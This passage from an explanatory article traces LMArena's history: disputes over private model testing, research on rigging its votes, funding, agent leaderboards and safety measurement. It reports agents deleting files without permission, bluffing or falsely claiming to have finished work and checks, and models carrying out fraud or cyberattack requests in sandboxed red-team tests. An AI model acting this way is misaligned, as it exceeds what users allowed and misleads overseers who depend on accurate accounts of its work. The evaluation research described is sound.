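He also objected to the charge that preview testing was undisclosed and biased the ranking. He said the Arena had done it for a long time and that users loved the secret code names and early access. Their enthusiasm is a good reason to keep preview testing, but it doesn't address the complaint about unpublished scores.

According to Angelopoulos, the researchers corrected some of their errors but not all. In their earlier abstract, they described the 112% gain as an improvement "on the arena distribution". In the abstract for the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, they are more careful in at least this respect and specify that they measured the gain on Arena-Hard. This partly answers LMArena's objection that an AI judge, not human voters, had scored the test. They also removed the companies' names, so Meta became "one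 provider" that tested 27 variants before releasing a model in second place.

Singh and colleagues still presented the same four main findings at NeurIPS: private testing, unequal access to data, the risk of overfitting and the quiet retirement of models. Latent Space wrote in its notes to the 2025 interview that the Arena's response had "demolished" the paper's claims, but that goes too far. LMArena showed that the 100-point figure was unfounded and that the 9% figure needed explaining. It did not refute the evidence that a few companies tested many variants and published only the scores they chose.

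### Bots and coordinated voting

Bots and coordinated voting don't come up in either interview, although both guests knew about the risk. In August 2024, a month before they recorded the first interview, researchers privately warned the Arena about a weakness. Chiang and Angelopoulos then worked with them on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, published in January 2025.

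The Arena hides the models' names partly to prevent people from voting for a favourite. The researchers could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy, so hiding the names protects the ranking less than it appears to. They simulated dishonest voting on a copy of the leaderboard. It took 696 votes to move the second-ranked model to first place, and 3,127 to move the fifth-ranked model there. The number of votes needed depends on how far apart the models are and how many votes they already have, so a new model is generally easier to move than an established one.

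A few thousand votes is very little for a site that had collected well over a million. The bigger obstacle is the number of conversations needed, because the site picks the models at random and a dishonest voter has to start many battles in which the target model never appears. In the simulation, lifting the fifth-ranked model to the top took about 206,000 conversations.

Many of the defences therefore aim to make it expensive to hold large numbers of conversations. The Arena already had bot protection, limits on how often a visitor could use the site, and a system for detecting malicious users. After the warning, it began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, another test for bots. According to the researchers' analysis, these measures make an attack substantially more expensive. In the 2025 interview, Angelopoulos said that about half the users were logged in.

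The Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard, but some could have gone undetected. Singh and colleagues also saw a risk in the Arena telling companies when testing of their models begins and which code names it uses, because the people with the strongest motive to cheat then know which models to vote for.

### When two votes decide first place

The order at the top can also depend on a handful of honest votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the winner. In an older set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing just two moved first place from one version of GPT-4 to another, and removing three changed which models were in the top five.

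In both votes, one of the GPT-4 versions unexpectedly lost, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect on scores in a Bradley-Terry model. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score about nine times as much as a win raises it. One careless vote for a much weaker model can therefore cancel out about nine expected wins.

Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. Removing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The result also depends on how close the leading models are. The researchers found similar fragility in basketball rankings, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. The Arena's leaderboard for image-reading models was less fragile than the one for text, since changing its leader required removing 28 of 29,845 votes.

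The ranking on MT-Bench, the Arena team's early static test, was much sturdier still. Its leader changed only after the researchers removed 92 of 3,355 human judgments, or 2.7%. They suggest this is because MT-Bench used expert judges and carefully written questions. But it covered only six models, so its leader may simply have been further ahead. The Arena ranks hundreds of models, and when the top two are nearly tied, a couple of unusual votes can decide which is first, even if nobody has cheated.

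## Who pays for the Arena, and what does it measure beyond text chat?

In the 2024 interview, Angelopoulos said he and Chiang were not "trying to make a buck". He described the team as an academic research lab that didn't have enough people to build everything it had planned, and promised volunteers credit for their work.

A year later Angelopoulos was running a company with $100 million from investors. In the 2025 interview, he said that Anjney Midha, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had "picked us out of the basement" at Berkeley. Midha gave the group grants, set up a legal entity for it and served as its first chief executive. The students were free to walk away, which would have left Midha with nothing. Sequoia, another venture firm, also gave them a grant. One of the hosts thought the company might already have existed by the first interview, but Angelopoulos did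 not give a date.

The founders considered staying at the university or forming a nonprofit, but decided that neither would bring in enough money. Their costs were high because Arena pays for every answer on the site, and Angelopoulos said it gets only the standard discounts for large customers from AI companies. But a nonprofit can also charge for its services, so his argument is mainly about raising money quickly. Investors put in $100 million before the company had anything to sell.

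Most of the $100 million was for running models and hiring staff. The company also rebuilt the website because Gradio, the simple tool behind the original, had become hard to develop further. Angelopoulos did not expect to spend all the money. He saw it as a way to afford a second bet if the first one failed.

### What the customers buy

In September 2025 the company launched its first paid service, AI Evaluations. Customers buy a certain number of battles, votes and prompts from the site's visitors. According to *Arena as Nielsen for LLMs*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, AI companies can use the service to test unreleased models, and other businesses can use it to find out which model suits their own work. The profile compares the business to Nielsen, which measures television audiences.

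The visitors aren't paid, so Arena has to give them other reasons to return. Angelopoulos called them fickle and said saving the chat histories of logged-in users had done a lot to keep them.

The company's valuation rose about fivefold in 17 months. The figures come from Wiggers's *LM Arena, the organization behind popular AI leaderboards, lands $100M* (2025), Latent Space's notes, and HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

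| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | No paid service yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

Annualised revenue is a projection from recent sales, so the January figure meant $2.5 million a month. Annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, but Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay for what they use and that Angelopoulos acknowledged the income was not recurring. Revenue could therefore fall quickly if a few large AI companies ran fewer tests.

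### Can a company buy a better rank?

In the 2025 interview, Angelopoulos called the public leaderboard "a charity" and a loss leader, a service that loses money but attracts customers to a profitable one. He promised that companies could not pay to add or remove a model, and that Arena would list released models regardless of their scores or whether their makers were customers.

The host pointed out that some preview models never reach the leaderboard. Angelopoulos asked who would care about the scores of unreleased models. This is a fair answer for someone choosing a model, but it doesn't address the complaint about selective release. Although customers can't buy favourable votes, they can pay to learn what voters like before the public ranking begins.

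Arena's own research suggests how valuable this information can be. In October 2026, Arena (2026) reported that it had trained image models using 5 million of its votes, together with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the live leaderboard. People who share the voters' taste probably got better pictures, but rivals without such data would be at a disadvantage.

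The founders addressed the conflict of interest in a 2026 interview on the podcast Equity, which TechCrunch published as *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. A summary of the episode lists OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as backers, but reports of the three funding rounds don't name them as investors, so the backing may be their spending as customers. Two of these companies also have indirect ties to the Arena, since Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed, which led the October round, have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively.

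The founders replied that the Arena's structure makes it neutral. Anonymous battles and a common scoring formula protect well against crude favouritism. But staff still decide how often each model appears, which votes to filter out and which adjustments to make by default, and these choices can affect a customer's rank.

There is no evidence that Arena has changed a score for a customer. It has a commercial reason not to, because favouring one AI company could drive away that company's rivals, who are also customers. This incentive does less to protect small companies and academic groups that don't buy anything.

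### Running code and finding experts

In the 2024 interview, one of the hosts asked whether ordinary voters could judge skilled work such as programming. Angelopoulos said better tools would help them. He wanted visitors to be able to run the code that models wrote, and he asked listeners to help build this.

By the 2025 interview, the company had launched Code Arena, which Angelopoulos described as a test of AI agents, models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The Arena now has separate leaderboards for building websites from written instructions and from images. The company has also tried using AI agents to test finished applications by clicking through them. In November 2026 it reported that using these testers to choose among several attempts raised a measure of success from 55.4% to 75.5%. A model trained with the testers' verdicts as its only reward gained 50 Arena points.

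Voters may lack the skill to judge specialist answers, and Code Arena doesn't solve that problem. Angelopoulos's approach in 2025 was to find the specialists already using the site. The new expert and occupational categories rank models for fields such as medicine, law and finance. Each field accounts for a single-digit percentage of users, but he said this was still a lot of people on a site with millions. One per cent of five million users is 50,000 people, although many of them may never vote. Their expertise is also hard to confirm, since a question about contract law may come from a lawyer or from a tenant in a dispute.

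### Images, video and Nano Banana

Angelopoulos had also asked for help with media other than text. The Arena now has leaderboards for understanding images, for generating and editing them, and for video. The video ranking began as a small experiment on the chat service Discord in summer 2025 and later moved to the Arena website.

The most famous image model discussed in the 2025 interview was Google's Nano Banana, which had appeared on the site under that code name before its release. The host said the name came from a Google product manager's nickname. Angelopoulos said the model had changed Google's market share and moved billions of dollars in the stock market. He gave no figures, and other news also affects Google's share price, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to the model. But the preview also brought new visitors to the Arena, and it shows that testing models before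 release can serve as publicity as well as research.

Both men admitted they had underestimated image generation. Angelopoulos now expected models that handle several media to be among the most economically valuable AI, with marketing and design as early uses.

He also contrasted the Arena with Artificial Analysis, a company that mainly reruns public benchmarks but also has its own arenas. In its video arena, visitors compare clips made in advance, while the Arena lets them enter their own prompts. The host liked the ready-made clips because he didn't have to wait and could learn from other people's prompts. Visitors' own prompts are better evidence of what people want to make, but they cost more because a model has to generate a new video each time.

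### Sending each question to the right model

A few months before the 2024 interview, the team released RouteLLM, which uses Arena votes to decide which model should answer a question. Chiang called it "somewhat useful" and hoped to train better versions on more votes. One of the hosts wondered whether such a router would have to be as intelligent as the best model it could choose.

Angelopoulos thought a very simple router could work well. It could send long questions, and any containing code or maths, to a large model and the rest to a cheap small one. He was less sure about choosing the best specialist for every question. The router would have to estimate each model's strengths from limited data, and its mistakes could make it worse than always using the best model overall.

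In February 2026 Arena released Max, which uses more than 5 million votes to send each prompt to the model it rates most capable for that prompt. This is the harder task Angelopoulos described, so Max should be compared with the best single model. With Max, Arena now directs users to some of the models it ranks.

### From models to harnesses

Late in the 2025 interview, the host asked how a company like Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, could work with the Arena. He said evaluations tend to focus on the model and overlook the harness, the software that gives the model tools and lets it act as an agent. Angelopoulos said this should perhaps change and that he would like Devin on the Arena.

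In September 2026 Arena published *HarnessTax*, a study of 21 combinations of models and harnesses (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi). The choice of harness could greatly affect cost even when success rates were similar. A ranking that ignores harnesses can therefore mislead a buyer about price even if it orders the models correctly.

### How Agent Arena works

Arena launched Agent Arena, its main test of agents, in June 2026. An agent may work for an hour, run commands and produce a folder of files, so it is impractical for a visitor to compare two agents side by side. Each session therefore uses one randomly chosen main model, and the ranking depends on what happens during the session.

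A fair comparison requires random assignment. If people with the hardest tasks chose the strongest models, those models could appear to fail more often than weaker ones. Random assignment gives each model a similar mix of people and tasks.

Arena started with five signals:

| Signal | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last click for a task is "approve" |
| Praise or complaint | The user's messages contain more explicit praise than complaints |
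| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's attempt to fix a mistake |
| Bash recovery | The agent needs few further commands after one fails through its own fault |
| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist |

For each signal, Arena estimates a treatment effect, which is the change in the outcome that comes from using a particular model:

effect of model A = average outcome with A − average outcome with a model drawn from the baseline

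The baseline is usually an equal mix of all the models. Suppose three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks. The baseline is 60%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If a fourth model that completes only 40% is added, the baseline falls to 55% and the best model's effect rises to +15, although it has not improved. These effects are therefore useful for comparing models at one time, but less useful for measuring progress over the years.

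Arena ranked models by the average of the five effects, giving recent sessions more weight. In August 2026, Arena (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 with a "net improvement" of 12.19% at $1.78 a task, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with 10.86% at $1.38. The method can also estimate the effects of tools, instructions and harnesses if Arena varies them at random, but at launch it varied only the main model.

The sessions include a lot of real work. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks; 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research. The agents wrote 40.3 million lines of code, and users downloaded finished work more than 50,000 times.

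Random assignment makes the tasks comparable, but users still decide whether to give feedback. If they abandon a poor agent without clicking "disapprove", the confirmed-success signal will miss the failure. The signals also measure very different things, and a simple average gives making up a tool as much weight as failing the task. Praise is a particularly weak sign of quality when users don't check the work. Arena found that agents sometimes "bluff" by presenting incomplete work as complete, and users could praise that work.

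### The November revision

On 18 November 2026, Arena changed the signals and definitions and introduced the Agent Arena Index, whose scores replaced the percentages. The site now has separate rankings for coding, knowledge work, chat and alignment. The coding ranking combines task completion, praise or complaint, steerability and reliability with bash commands. It no longer includes tool hallucination.

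Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November covered 69 models and more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. But on task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1,346, followed by Fable with 1,338 and Opus with 1,334. Most of Fable's overall lead over Opus must therefore come from the other signals.

Fable's median task cost $33.11 and took an hour, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1,291 at $2.17 and about 17 minutes per task. The overall index may overstate the value of the most expensive model for someone who mainly needs finished code.

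### The Alignment Index

An agent can finish a job and still do something its user would never have allowed. In October 2026, Arena announced its Alignment Index along with the $200 million funding round. The index compares 27 models using 90,000 real agent sessions. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, it looks for three main kinds of failure:

- **Unauthorised action:** the agent does something the user did not ask for. Arena found agents that deleted files without permission.
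- **False attribution:** the agent credits a statement or fact to the wrong source.
- **Deceptive completion:** the agent says it has finished something when it has not. Some agents claimed to have made checks that they had never performed.

Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and a Claude Fable model ninth. Arena also reported that newer generations of models did better.

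The company argued that fixed tests stop working when models can detect a test, and that a neutral third party should check how models behave in real use. Real sessions help with the detection problem because the agent is doing a job that somebody wants done.

But they are harder to score. A judge has to work out what the user permitted, which may be unclear from a short instruction, and compare the agent's account of its work with what it did. Nobody could easily read 90,000 long sessions, so the scoring probably relies on AI judges, which have their own biases. In a separate study, Arena found that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

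Small differences in rank also mean little if serious failures are rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an independent analysis, found severe overselling of results in 1.8% of coding sessions. If the Alignment Index's sessions were divided equally among the models, each model would have about 3,300. A measured failure rate of 1.8% would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3% to 2.3%, which could include the rates of several neighbouring models.

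The independent analysis could not reliably compare models because each model had worked on a different, non-random set of tasks. Arena has an advantage here if it uses the randomly assigned sessions from Agent Arena.

### Red teaming

The Alignment Index concerns harm that users did not ask for. Red teaming, the remaining item on the 2024 wish list, tests whether people can deliberately get a model to do something harmful. Angelopoulos saw it as a game, since the attacker either breaks the model's safeguards or fails. The team could use an extended Bradley-Terry model to score attackers, AI models and types of attack together. An AI model would then get more credit for resisting a skilled attacker than a beginner.

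The team already had an early version, Red Team Arena. Chiang suggested a game in which players would try to extract a password hidden in a model's instructions. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $100M to become the people's voice* (June 2025) still described red teaming as an early-stage product.

Arena published its first agent safety leaderboard on 3 December 2026. According to 凤凰网科技's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), another Chinese report, Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations. The requests involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena ran each request five times on each of fifteen open-weight models in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Other AI models judged whether the tested models had helped.

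On average, the models carried out the request in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small did so in 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. The models helped with fraud more often (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%). When a model began by using a tool, it complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it began with a written reply. In 29.5% of cases, the model acted first and refused afterwards, so a test of the final answer alone would have missed the earlier action.

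Repeating a request made success more likely. On average, the models carried out 28.8% of the requests at least once in five tries, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash carried out 68.3%. If MiniMax had the same independent 44.2% chance of complying on every try, its figure would have been about 95%, so it must have consistently refused some requests and repeatedly complied with others.

This leaderboard measures how models respond to dangerous requests more than how well they resist skilled opponents, because it doesn't score human attackers or let them adapt after a refusal. It also leaves out GPT, Claude and Gemini, though Arena plans to test closed models in the same way.
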